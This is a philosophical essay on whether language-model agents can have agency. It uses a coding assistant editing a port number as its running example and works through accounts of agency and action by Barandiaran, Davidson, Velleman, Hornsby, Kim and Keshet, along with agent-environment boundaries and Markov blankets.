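# Whether neural networks can have agency if no separate actor can be found in them

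## The definition of agency and two arguments against applying it to networks

Agency is the capacity of an actor to act on an environment. Philosophers use the concept to separate what people do from what happens to them, and biologists look for the evolutionary roots of agency. Engineers now use the word "agent" for software built around a language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People disagree about whether such software has agency in anything like the older senses, partly because it is hard to find anything inside it that could be the actor.

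A programmer asks a coding assistant to change a port number in a settings file from 8080 to 9090. A program around the language model joins the request and the text of the file into one long input. The model outputs a short piece of structured text with the name of an editing tool, the name of the file and the new line. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes this standard pattern, in which an external controller parses the model's structured call and routes it to the tool, as direct invocation. The tool then writes the new line to the disk. Without the programmer ever opening the file, it contains 9090 a few seconds after the request.

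It is unclear who or what edited the file. The language model did not write to the disk. The tool did, but it would have written any line the controller passed to it. The programmer wanted the change but did not make it, and the company that trained the model did not know about the file. One could credit the edit to the whole system, or hold that nobody edited the file and a chain of events changed it.

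### A minimal definition and a stricter one

The definition in the first sentence above is too broad to settle the matter. If an actor is anything that produces an effect, and acting is producing one, then a river that wears away its banks has agency, as does an acid that dissolves zinc and every link in the editing chain down to the disk. To exclude anything, the definition needs narrower meanings of "actor" and "act".

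Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, made the best-known attempt to define agency systematically. They reviewed eight earlier definitions, including the one in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They objected that most of these definitions rest on intuitive notions of action, perception and goal, so a reader must already understand action to apply them. They started instead from a description they considered uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They drew three conditions from this description. Each is necessary, and they hold that the three together are sufficient.

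The boundary condition, which Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality, is that one can distinguish the system from its surroundings. An observer can define a boundary around almost anything. A table, a pen, some paper and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are mechanically connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on a person who wants to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the robots people call agents usually have unity only in these two senses. They require that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings. Otherwise its boundary would depend on an observer, who is also an agent and would need another observer to define their own boundary, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) uses the same regress to justify the condition.

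The next condition is the source condition, or interactional asymmetry, which requires that what the system does originate in it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The difference is clear in this example but hard to state exactly, and Barandiaran and colleagues reject two obvious ways of doing so. The first is that an agent supplies the energy for what happens. But a gliding bird acts by steering with slight movements while the wind carries it. The second is a statistical test of whether changes in the system precede and predict changes in its surroundings. But except for a split second at the edge, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it differ too little for such measures to distinguish them in practice, even though only the diver is acting.

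Their own proposal is that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of the environment:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   where p belongs to Q
```

The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions and constraints under which the two interact, and p for some of those conditions. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the system alters p as a function of its own state during an interval T. For example, a diver interacts with solid ground before jumping, then changes the constraints with a few muscle movements, and gravity produces the fall. The environment can alter such constraints by accident, whereas an agent does so systematically and repeatedly. The paper describes this account of asymmetry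 as still incomplete.

A system could satisfy both conditions and still not be acting. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease starts in that person's own body, but nobody counts it as something the person does. On this view, the tremor isn't an action because no goal or norm regulates it, so the third requirement is a goal condition (normativity). Norms differ from laws of nature, such as gravity, in that a system can fail to meet them. Here too the norm must be the system's own, so an observer's judgement that the behaviour is useful or correct is not enough.

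Barandiaran and colleagues applied the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Boundary | Source | Goal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

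The bacterium qualifies as an agent because of how it is organised, and the full definition generalises from that organisation. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. The network also alters its own interaction with the environment in ways that help to keep some of those processes going. Its norms come from this organisation too, since some conditions are good for its continuation and others are bad. Living cells are the simplest example, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive, and they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such networks. The definition does not rule out machines, although a machine that does nothing to sustain itself would not qualify. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*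 (2024) uses the three conditions to compare natural agency with the operations of language models.

Some authors, including Abel and colleagues, add adaptation as a fourth condition, though Abel and colleagues note that the 2009 definition includes it in normativity. In the 2009 definition, a change is adaptive if it helps the system maintain itself. Abel and colleagues use "adaptivity" to mean whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. In a more demanding sense, a system adapts only if it changes what it does because its actions have come to have different effects. A thermostat does not adapt in this sense. It responds to a cold room, but if someone rewires it so that its "on" signal starts the air conditioning, it will keep sending that signal as the room gets colder.

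Agency in any of these senses is distinct from consciousness, free will and moral responsibility. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* lists consciousness as only one of many properties that philosophers have proposed as constitutive of agency, and the three conditions of 2009 do not include it. They do not include free will either, although the philosopher Helen Steward, whose position *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses, holds that "agency itself is incompatible with determinism". A bacterium can be an agent without being morally responsible for where it swims, and *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* places philosophical debates on morality at the fourth of its levels of agency.

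### How a network is trained and run

A neural network is a very large arithmetic function. It takes numbers as input, and its successive layers multiply them by other numbers, called weights, and combine the results to produce new numbers as output. A large language model may have more than a trillion weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

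Nobody writes the weights by hand. As van Duijn and colleagues describe the process, the weights begin at random values. In the first stage, pretraining, a training program feeds the network enormous quantities of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights so as to raise the sum

```
L = Σ log P(u_i | u_(i−k), …, u_(i−1); Θ)
```

where u_i is the token that actually came next in the text, the tokens before it are the k that the network had as input, and Θ is the weights. Put less formally, the program keeps shifting the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to what the text really contained. Further stages follow. The developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable answers, and then adjust the weights again to favour outputs that people preferred, or that an automatic checker could verify, such as code that compiles. After that the weights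 normally stay fixed while people use the model.

To generate text, a program runs the network repeatedly. After each forward pass, it picks one token at random according to the probabilities (this is called sampling) and adds it to the input for the next pass. An answer of five hundred tokens therefore takes about five hundred forward passes, and because sampling is random, the same request can produce different answers. During pretraining, by contrast, the next input always contains the true token from the text, whatever the network predicted. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models "memory-less functions". A model's output can depend on yesterday's conversation only if something puts the record of that conversation back into the input.

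That is the job of the harness, the program around the model in the file case. It assembles the input, calls the model, runs the tools and keeps the records. It also feeds the results back to the model. If the settings file had been read-only, the harness would have added the error message to the next input, and the model might then have output a call to change the file's permissions. The textbook describes an "agentic" language model as the model plus the harness. It defines agents in general as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This definition is workable for building things, but it doesn't explain what it is to perform an action, and the sceptic doubts that anything in a network performs actions.

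### Two arguments for withholding agency

One doubt starts from the hardware. A full physical account of the file edit would cover voltages in the chips that carried out the forward passes, signals between machines and changes of charge in a storage device. Each event follows from earlier ones under physical law, and the account is complete without mentioning an actor. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, actions take the place of events and norms take the place of laws. A sceptic might find both actions and norms lacking here. Barandiaran traces agency upwards from self-maintaining protocells and does not use the contrast against machines in this way. The numbered wording here is a reconstruction, not any one philosopher's text.

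1. Acting requires an actor, and an actor is something distinct from physical interaction.
2. A neural network, in training and in use, is only physical interaction.
3. So a network contains no actor.
4. So a network does not act, and it has no agency.

This argument does not depend on how well the network performs. If premise 2 held for both, the argument would apply equally to a system that ran a company for a year and one that changed a port number. A defender of network agency therefore has to dispute one of the premises.

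The other argument is about how readily people see agents. Crook reports that, according to psychologists and neuroscientists, people recognise agents automatically and unconsciously, using cues such as self-propelled motion and the reliable pursuit of some outcome. Careful definitions also rely on these judgements, though less directly. Barandiaran and colleagues took their three conditions from common usage. As evidence that the conditions are sufficient, they said they found it very difficult to conceive of a system that met all three and was not an agent, although they maintain that no term in their final definition presupposes agency. A sceptic can ask what basis there is for attributing agency besides these judgements.

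1. The only test of whether a system is an agent is whether human beings recognise it as one.
2. To recognise a system as an agent is already to take it to be an agent.
3. So anyone who attributes agency to a network by this test presupposes the agency they claim to have found.
4. An attribution that presupposes its own truth gives no reason to believe it.
5. So nobody has a reason to believe that a network has agency.

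The argument from circularity has a weaker conclusion than the argument from physics. It leaves open that some network is an agent and denies only that anyone could have grounds for thinking so. In the file case, someone who accepts the argument from physics has to deny that the network edited the file, even if it is natural to say that it did. Someone who accepts only the argument from circularity can still say it, as a description of how the assistant seems to the programmer.

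## Whether an actor must be more than physical events

The argument from physics depends on its first premise, that an actor is something distinct from physical interaction. For the argument to work, "distinct" must mean that the actor exists in addition to the events in the system, so that a complete list of those events would leave the actor out. If "distinct" meant only that one can tell the acting system apart from its surroundings, a purely physical system could qualify, and it would not follow from premise 2 that a network contains no actor.

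### Neurons in place of multiplications

Suppose the programmer changes the port number by hand. Light from the screen reaches her eyes, cells fire in her visual cortex and then in her motor cortex, signals travel down her arm, and a muscle contracts so that her finger presses the 9. Each event follows from earlier ones under physical law, as the voltages in the chips did, and the account is complete without mentioning an actor. If we replace the network in premise 2 with a human being, the same steps lead to the conclusion that the human contains no actor, does not act and has no agency.

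After the substitution, someone who believes the programmer edits the file when she types the new number needs some other reason to deny that a network could edit it. The substitution does not prove that any network has agency, and it does not depend on brains working like language models. Brains and language models differ in many ways, but none of those differences is part of premise 2.

In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby imagines someone called Jane who receives a detailed account of nerve impulses that never mentions the organism in which they occur. Jane is told that she now knows everything that happens when a person moves his arm at will. She understands how the arm comes to move, but she cannot find anyone in the account who moves it. Hornsby finds the same puzzle in David Hume, who looked at muscles and nerves and concluded that people have no power to move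 their limbs, only a power to move the "animal spirits" inside them. In her view, Jane and Hume are looking in the wrong place, because a human being moves the arm and there is no human being inside a skull. Someone who searches a network's internal numbers for an actor is in much the same position as Jane, and learns as little from not finding one.

Anyone who keeps the first premise must either accept that humans do not act or find something in humans besides physical interaction.

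### Accepting the result for humans as well

In the *Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argued that people are mistaken to put a doer behind the deed. People say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were separate from the flash, although the flash is all there is. He thought they make the same mistake when they imagine a strong man behind his strength who could have chosen to be weak. He used this argument to criticize blame, since lambs can hold birds of prey responsible for eating them only if they believe that the birds were free to be lambs.

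This position is of little use to someone who wants to deny agency to networks in particular. If there was no actor when the coding assistant changed the file, there was also none when the programmer asked for the change or when engineers trained the model. People would also need new words to distinguish a finger that presses a key from one that slips, a distinction the word "action" now marks. Nietzsche accepted that there are deeds and denied only that there is a separate doer behind them, which conflicts with the other half of premise 1, that acting requires an actor. On his view, one could say that editing took place in both cases without an editor.

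### Actions as events with the right causes

Anyone who drops the premise that an actor must be more than physical events has to explain what makes an event an action without adding a separate actor. A person's arm can go up because they raise it or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because someone tickles them while they sleep. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume held that a movement is an action when it is caused by a desire, a volition or an act of will.

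Donald Davidson defended a modern version of this answer in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) and developed it in later essays. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so. The want and the belief make adding the sage reasonable, but they aren't enough to make it his action. He might have both and still drop the sage in only because someone joggled his hand. The want and the belief also have to cause what he does. Explaining intentional action by mental causes is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard theory.

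A. I. Melden had earlier objected that causes of this sort could explain only further happenings, so a person whose desires cause his movements would be a "helpless victim". Davidson traced the objection to an assumption that every cause needs a causer. If my action has a cause, it seems that either I caused it, and one can ask what caused my causing it, and so on forever, or I did not, and the action merely happened to me. Davidson replied that "some causes have no agents". These include a person's beliefs and desires, which are not things the person does. Because they are reasons as well as causes, their effects count as the person's free and intentional actions.

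He also offered an explanation of why actors don't appear in physics. Suppose that the hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Some law of nature covers the case, but it would be absurd to expect that law to be stated in terms of newspapers, and nearly as absurd to expect it to be stated in terms of hurricanes. Likewise, the laws that connect reasons with actions may be stated only in neurological, chemical or physical terms. So even if a complete physical account of a brain or a network never uses the word "actor", someone may still have acted. Whether a network acts depends on whether it has states that work as beliefs and desires do, and whether those states cause its outputs in the right way.

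Defining "in the right way" proved to be the hard part. In *Freedom to Act*, a later essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. Yet, as *On deviant causal chains* points out, the want and the belief both rationalise the movement and causally explain it, so a simple causal theory would count it as an action. Requiring that they first produce a want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that new want could also unnerve him. Davidson had once believed that he could define the right way without circularity, but he later gave up hope of doing so.

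A network could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the request for port 9090 disturbs the model so badly that it outputs nonsense, and the controller happens to parse the nonsense as an instruction to write 9090. An internal state that stood for the requested number would have caused a matching edit, but the match would be an accident. Applying the causal theory to a network therefore requires checking how the state caused the output, as well as whether the two match.

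### Whether the agent disappears from the causal story

In the climber's case, the want and the belief caused what happened, and the climber did nothing. David Velleman argued in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that the same complaint applies even when nothing goes wrong. The standard story includes a desire, a belief and the movement they cause, but no person doing anything. The person seems to be merely the place where these events occur. As Hornsby reports, Velleman thought the standard story was adequate for people who are in some way estranged from what they do, such as an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, or someone who says afterwards, "It was my resentment speaking". He thought the story needed something more to account for action in the full sense.

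According to Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, Velleman looked for "events and states to play the role of the agent"; he did not add an agent over and above them. People ordinarily say that an agent considers competing motives, judges which gives the better reason and sides with that one. In the 1992 paper, a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role by adding its force to whichever motive the person judges to have the better reasons behind it. The climber's nerves gave way without any such process. In the publisher's description of Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, the more general thesis is that acting for a reason depends on an aim that all action has. Other philosophers chose different states. On Himmelreich's reading, Harry Frankfurt chose the motives that a person wants to have, and Gary Watson chose the person's values.

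If any of these proposals is right, an actor is a set of states with a particular function, and a network could contain one even though it consists only of physical events. The test would be whether anything in the network assesses possible outputs against reasons and thereby determines which one the network produces. Perhaps nothing does, but that would be a finding about the particular network examined.

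Hornsby thinks Velleman was wrong to look for the agent among mental states. When a driver slams on the brakes, the action is her slamming on the brakes, so anyone who picks out the action usually picks out the agent too. On Hornsby's account, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it at will, so that it rises because she tries. If a neuroscientist intervenes between her trying and the arm's rising, the arm goes up but she has not exercised that capacity. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since it explains raising an arm in terms of a capacity to raise it. It also concerns human beings and gives no test for anything else. Still, it counts against searching for an actor inside a network, because the thing with the capacity would be some larger system, perhaps the model together with its harness.

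### Whether physical causes leave a goal anything to do

Davidson and Velleman both need mental states to cause things. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is known for an argument that they cannot, at least if mental states are something different from the physical states on which they depend. In outline, the exclusion argument runs:

1. Every bodily movement has a physical cause, such as the firing of certain neurons.
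2. A desire depends on the state of the brain but is distinct from it and belongs to a higher level of description.
3. A state and a distinct higher-level state do not both cause the same effect.
4. So the desire does not cause the movement.

In a network, the chips' voltages or the numbers that pass between layers would take the place of the neurons. These already account for the output, so a goal that the network represents would play no part in causing it. Himmelreich shows that the disappearing agent is the same problem one level up, where desires and beliefs are the lower-level causes and seem to leave the person nothing to cause.

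Philosophers have rejected each of the premises. Some deny step 2 and hold that the desire is identical to the neural state, so there is only one cause. Others dispute step 3. Its supporters usually argue that effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes each, as a death does when two bullets reach the victim at once. According to Himmelreich, Karen Bennett replied that causes on different levels are not like two bullets.

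The interventionist reply, which James Woodward developed, starts from what it means to be a cause. A variable is a cause of an outcome if changing the variable would change the outcome. Christian List and Peter Menzies applied a related test of difference-making to Kim's problem. In their version, F makes a difference to G when two conditions hold:

```
(i)  G is present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present
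(ii) G is absent in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent
```

Let F be the goal of setting the port to 9090, as the network represents it, and let G be a file that ends up with 9090 in it. If the programmer had worded the request differently, the exact numbers inside the network would have been different, but the same edit would have followed as long as they still represented the same goal. The exact numbers therefore fail condition (ii), because the edit can occur without them. The goal passes if the edit occurs whenever the network represents that goal and does not occur when it represents another. On this test, the goal is a cause and the exact numbers are not. List and Menzies can even keep step 3, because here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

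This result depends on facts about the network. If small changes in the numbers stopped the edit even though the goal stayed the same, the goal would fail condition (i). The result also depends on which situations count as "relevantly similar", since a goal would fail the test if they included one where the disk was full. Because of random sampling, the same goal may lead to the edit in 98 runs out of 100, so a test for language models would have to compare probabilities. A state can also pass the test without belonging to an agent. For example, a thermostat's setting is a cause of the heating, because turning it up changes whether the heating comes on. The interventionist reply shows that physics does not prevent a represented goal from being a cause, but being an agent requires more than having a causally effective goal.

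### Agents as a special kind of cause

A sceptic could deny agency to networks but not to humans by saying that humans have a causal power that networks lack. On agent-causal theories, the agent, a thing that lasts through time, causes an action's result, rather than any event or state in the agent. Roderick Chisholm argued that sentences such as "Jones killed his uncle" are sometimes true and imply that an agent brought something about. In Helen Steward's version, as Himmelreich describes it, the agent has the special role of sustaining the process of action.

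These theories do not easily support a contrast between humans and networks. Chisholm's evidence comes from ordinary language, and people also say that the assistant edited the file. If agent causation does not appear in a physical account of a brain, its absence from a physical account of a network is no evidence that the network lacks it. A defender could answer that people know their own power to act from experience. This would be a reason to think that humans have the power, but would not show that only humans have it. Steward requires indeterminism for agency, but indeterminism alone cannot distinguish humans from networks, because a programmer can connect a network's sampling step to a source of physical randomness.

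Naturalised versions describe the power in scientific terms. In his doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) draws on thermodynamics and systems biology to propose eight criteria that, he argues, together describe a system that is itself the causal source of its actions. He also argues that an organism's behaviour depends mainly on what its internal states mean to it, and much less on the biochemical details that carry the meaning at a given moment. This is close to what List and Menzies require of a higher-level cause, but Potter adds the condition that the states mean something to the organism.

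If Potter is right, an organism can be an actor because of how its physical parts work together, and premise 1 is false on its strong reading. Being only physical interaction would then not rule out agency in a network, so the sceptic would have to show that networks lack some feature that living agents have, such as goals that arise from keeping themselves alive. Agency might also be a matter of degree. Potter compares someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed their family with someone who steals it for fun. Both exercise some agency, but the first has less control over the situation.

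### Keshet's case against language models

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet (2026) argues that a system can be morally responsible only if it can make commitments. To do so, it must have states that are about things in a way that has meaning for the system itself (intrinsic intentionality), and it must be able to take its actions as its own. He holds that, because of how they work, models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, meet neither condition. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading has meaning for the people who use it but not for the thermometer. Keshet puts the outputs of language models in the same class as the thermometer's reading.

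Keshet's conditions for agency are demanding. A bacterium makes no commitments, yet Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent, so a network could fail Keshet's conditions and still have agency in their sense. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he cannot rely on the fact that networks are physical. He has to identify something that a brain has and a network lacks, and one can test his argument by asking whether it would count equally against neurons.

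Keshet claims in his title that random selection among tokens is not choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. This is correct, and it is a good reply to anyone who takes varied outputs as a sign of free will. But random firing in a neuron would not make a person the author of a movement either. Nobody concludes from this that people never choose, since a choice might depend on other processes in the brain. A network's choice might likewise depend on the forward pass, which computes the probabilities that the sampling step draws from. Keshet also would not regard the model as any more of an agent if the randomness were removed and it always took the most probable token.

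Keshet also argues that training rewards correct prediction of the next token, and that this target encodes statistical regularities of language but not meaning or truth. However, natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, and reproduction does not encode meaning or truth either. People came to understand things anyway, so one cannot infer what a system understands from the target that shaped it. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but not of the later stages, where the model's own outputs are rated.

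Keshet takes from John Searle the argument that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. But neurons also fire in response to chemical and electrical signals, not meanings. If understanding can arise in a brain, as Keshet accepts, then rule-following parts do not by themselves prevent the whole from understanding. He would need to name the further physical property that brains have, but he stays neutral on what it is.

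The argument from grounding is stronger. A model trained only on text learns words only through their relations to other words, whereas a child's brain is connected to eyes and hands and learns "dog" partly from dogs. Replacing multiplications with neurons does not remove this difference, because it lies in how the system connects to the world. But engineers can reduce it. Some models now take images and sound as input, and a coding assistant receives an error message when it tries to change a read-only file. Keshet answers that models with several kinds of input still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that are not there. This is evidence that current systems are weakly grounded, but it does not show that a network could never be grounded enough.

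He applies a similar argument to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models may compare several lines of reasoning, but in his view they choose by likelihood, consistency or an external score, and do not recognise a reason as a reason. Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism if actions respond to reasons. He argues that the models fail this standard too, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". This assumes that a system governed by statistical correlations cannot also respond to reasons. A neuroscientist could describe a person's deliberation as competition between groups of cells, without mentioning reasons, even though the person might be responding to them. As with the exclusion argument, a statistical description at one level does not settle whether a system responds to reasons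 at another.

The remaining claim is that models cannot take their actions as their own. Keshet gives the example of a model that generates a statement that people ought to keep promises and, in a later context, a justification for breaking them, but cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. No single neuron can own an action either, so we should compare a whole person with a whole system, including any records its harness keeps. A person with no memory of the earlier conversation could not reconcile the two statements either. But people usually remember their promises and feel bound by them, which is a real difference if no artificial system does anything comparable. Establishing that none does would require studying how such systems treat their own earlier outputs, because it does not follow from their producing text one token at a time.

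## Where an actor ends and which part of a language model it could be

On the weaker reading of premise 1, an actor only has to meet the boundary condition. A bacterium meets it because a membrane separates it from the water, even though it consists only of chemistry. A sceptic who adopts this reading has to argue either that a language model has no comparable boundary or that nothing with such a boundary could have edited the programmer's file, and both claims depend on what counts as a boundary.

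### Boundaries that move

In a 1929 essay, the physicist Niels Bohr wrote about feeling one's way around a dark room with a stick. If you hold the stick loosely, it feels like an object in your hand, but if you grip it firmly, you stop noticing it and feel the furniture at its far end. The wood and the hand are the same either way, so you can't tell from the materials whether the stick is part of the explorer or part of the room.

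Engineers face a similar choice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. They divide the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which returns states and rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play Atari games. Engineers usually shrink the game's high-resolution screen image before the neural network receives it. One can count the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first.

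The program behaves identically under both descriptions, but some of the theory's basic quantities change. One is Q*(s, a), the highest total reward one can expect after taking action a in state s, where later rewards usually count for less. The state s is whatever crosses the boundary. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Suppose A and B look the same once the image has been shrunk. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, there are two states, and Q* is 1 in A and 0 in B. If it belongs to the environment, there is one state, and Q* is 0.5.

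Jiang points out that the optimal policy can also change. For example, we can add a second action and let A occur 60% of the time. Going left earns 1 in A and nothing in B, and going right earns the reverse.

| What crosses the boundary | Optimal policy | Average reward of that policy | Average reward of always going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full screen | Left in A, right in B | 1 | 0.6 |
| The shrunken image | Always left | 0.6 | 0.6 |

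A program that always goes left plays perfectly under one boundary and poorly under the other. The last column is the same for both, because we can measure a policy's average reward by running it, without deciding where the agent begins.

Even whether the environment is random depends on where the boundary between actor and environment is drawn. A game may look unpredictable to someone who sees only the screen, but it is deterministic if the state includes the computer's whole memory, with the program that generates its random numbers. The sampling step of a language model raises the same issue. If sampling is part of the actor, the actor picks each token, but if it is part of the environment, the actor only supplies probabilities.

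Jiang's result shows that the claim "this program acts optimally" is incomplete until someone says where the program starts. Abel and colleagues argue the same of "this program is an agent". Jiang's result is about descriptions of a system and gives no reason to think that the system has no edges. All the boundaries he considers lie somewhere on the path from the game's memory to the network.

### Whether separation exists outside the observer's model

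Readers debated a stronger claim in the comments on *We are confused about agency*, a post on the rationality and AI safety forum LessWrong. One commenter held that people are confused about agency because they are confused about what it is to be a separate entity that can act. On this view, separation comes from how people frame their observations and can't be found in the world itself.

A second commenter objected that this argument would also abolish the difference between a chair and the floor. A chair's molecules bond much more strongly to one another than to the floor, and a histogram of bond strengths might show the gap. Two people who exchange comments online are likewise distinct, because far more information flows within each brain than between them. The commenter also compared the world to a network of two separate clusters after someone adds a very weak link between every pair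 of points. Every point is then connected to every other, but the strengths of the links still distinguish the two clusters.

The first commenter replied that people can notice such gaps only by using a model of the world, so nobody could check whether the separation would exist without one. They conceded that treating things as separate makes predictions more accurate, and that they had perhaps overstated the point about physical separation.

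This disagreement matters less for agency than it first seems. The concession about prediction is enough for the boundary condition, because a bond's strength is the same whoever measures it. Still, someone has to choose which quantity to measure. For a dog the choice hardly matters, because its body holds together, most of its nerve signals stay inside it, and it moves as one thing. In a data centre, bond strength picks out a chip or a circuit board, while information flow picks out the group of chips that together run one copy of a model. Neither measure picks out a conversation, because many conversations pass through the same chips and one conversation can move between machines.

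### Markov blankets

Statisticians have an exact notion of a boundary that does not depend on physical shape. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside from what is outside. Let I stand for the internal states, E for the external states and B for the states of the boundary. Then B is a Markov blanket if

```
P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)
```

Once we know the state of the boundary, B, we can learn nothing more about the inside, I, from the outside, E. Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for networks of statistical variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to living things and divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

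A language model has a Markov blanket in this sense. Let I be its activations, the numbers it computes during its forward passes. Let B be the stream of tokens it receives and produces, and let E be everything else, including the programmer and her file. With the weights fixed, someone who knew every token could calculate every activation, and knowing why the programmer wanted port 9090 would not help them do so. The input tokens serve as sensory states and the output tokens as active states.

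The independence holds only if the weights are fixed and known. Otherwise, the activations would also carry information about the model's training text. Even with known weights, the independence is only approximate on real hardware, because rounding errors can vary with the number of other requests a server processes at the same time. Other people's traffic may therefore slightly affect the activations without passing through the tokens.

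A pocket calculator has a Markov blanket for the same reason. The keys someone presses determine the contents of its memory, whether the person is doing taxes or homework. One network also has many blankets. Within a single forward pass, the activations that leave one layer determine everything in the layers above it, so they screen those layers off from the layers below. If every Markov blanket enclosed an actor, a network with eighty layers would contain dozens of actors, one inside another.

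In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticised the step from statistics to real boundaries. They distinguished between a blanket as a feature of a statistical model and a blanket as a real boundary between an organism and its environment. The mathematics supports only the first, and a claim about the second needs further assumptions. The calculator and the eighty layers support this criticism, because in both cases the formula holds once we have chosen the variables but gives us no way to determine which choice matters.

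One could also require, as the second commenter suggests, that much less information cross the boundary than moves around inside it. At each step, a language model outputs far less information than its layers can pass to each other. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. If the network passes 4,096 sixteen-bit activations from layer to layer for every token, these can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

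These figures are capacities, however, and one could recover everything the activations contain about the conversation from the tokens and the weights. The gap also shrinks as the text grows, since 4,000 tokens can carry as many bits as the 4,096 activations. A calculator has a gap too, since one of twenty keys carries about 4.3 bits and a twelve-digit memory holds about 40. That ratio of nine is smaller than 4,000, but it is hard to see why any particular ratio should turn a mechanism into an actor.

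Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem because they require a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell builds and repairs its own membrane, whereas a calculator does nothing to maintain its case. A language model produces part of its own token stream, but it does not make its weights or the machines that run them, and Barandiaran and Almendros conclude in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that language models fail this stricter condition. The weaker condition requires only that an observer can find a boundary, and a language model has many such boundaries. A sceptic who relies on the weaker condition therefore can't say that nothing in or around the network could be an actor, because there are many candidates and the difficulty is choosing among them.

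### Candidates in a thousand conversations

Suppose a company has copied the weights of one model onto twenty groups of machines. Together they serve 1,000 conversations, each with a different programmer who asks for changes to a file. Each conversation contains ten answers of 500 tokens, so all the conversations together take 1,000 × 10 × 500 = 5,000,000 forward passes.

An actor has to last long enough to do what we credit it with. We also need a way to count actors, or we could not tell whether the same one made two edits. The actor also has to control the output, since something may last and be easy to count without doing anything.

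| Candidate | How long it lasts | How many there are | Its part in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until the company deletes them | 1, in 20 copies | The same in every conversation |
| One forward pass | Usually a fraction of a second | 5,000,000 | Sets the probabilities for one token |
| One conversation | As long as someone keeps the record | 1,000, or more if users branch them | Links each pass to the earlier ones |
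| The character portrayed | As long as the outputs fit it | 1, 1,000 or more | Disputed |
| The model plus its harness | As long as the harness keeps its records | Depends on which sessions share records | Produces the call and carries it out |
| The model plus people | Varies with the people included | No fixed number | Includes the request and the training |

The weights do well on the first two tests. People often have them in mind when they say that "the model" did something, and they store the model's general knowledge. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that people are talking to the weights. According to the summary in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), his argument is that weights are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them.

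Treating the weights as the actor also raises a problem about control. The weights are identical in all 1,000 conversations, so they cannot explain why the output was 9090 in one and a deleted line in another. If the assistant made the same unusual mistake in 900 of the files, though, we would look for the reason in the weights, because they can explain what the conversations have in common. This makes the weights more like a disposition that many actors share than like an actor.

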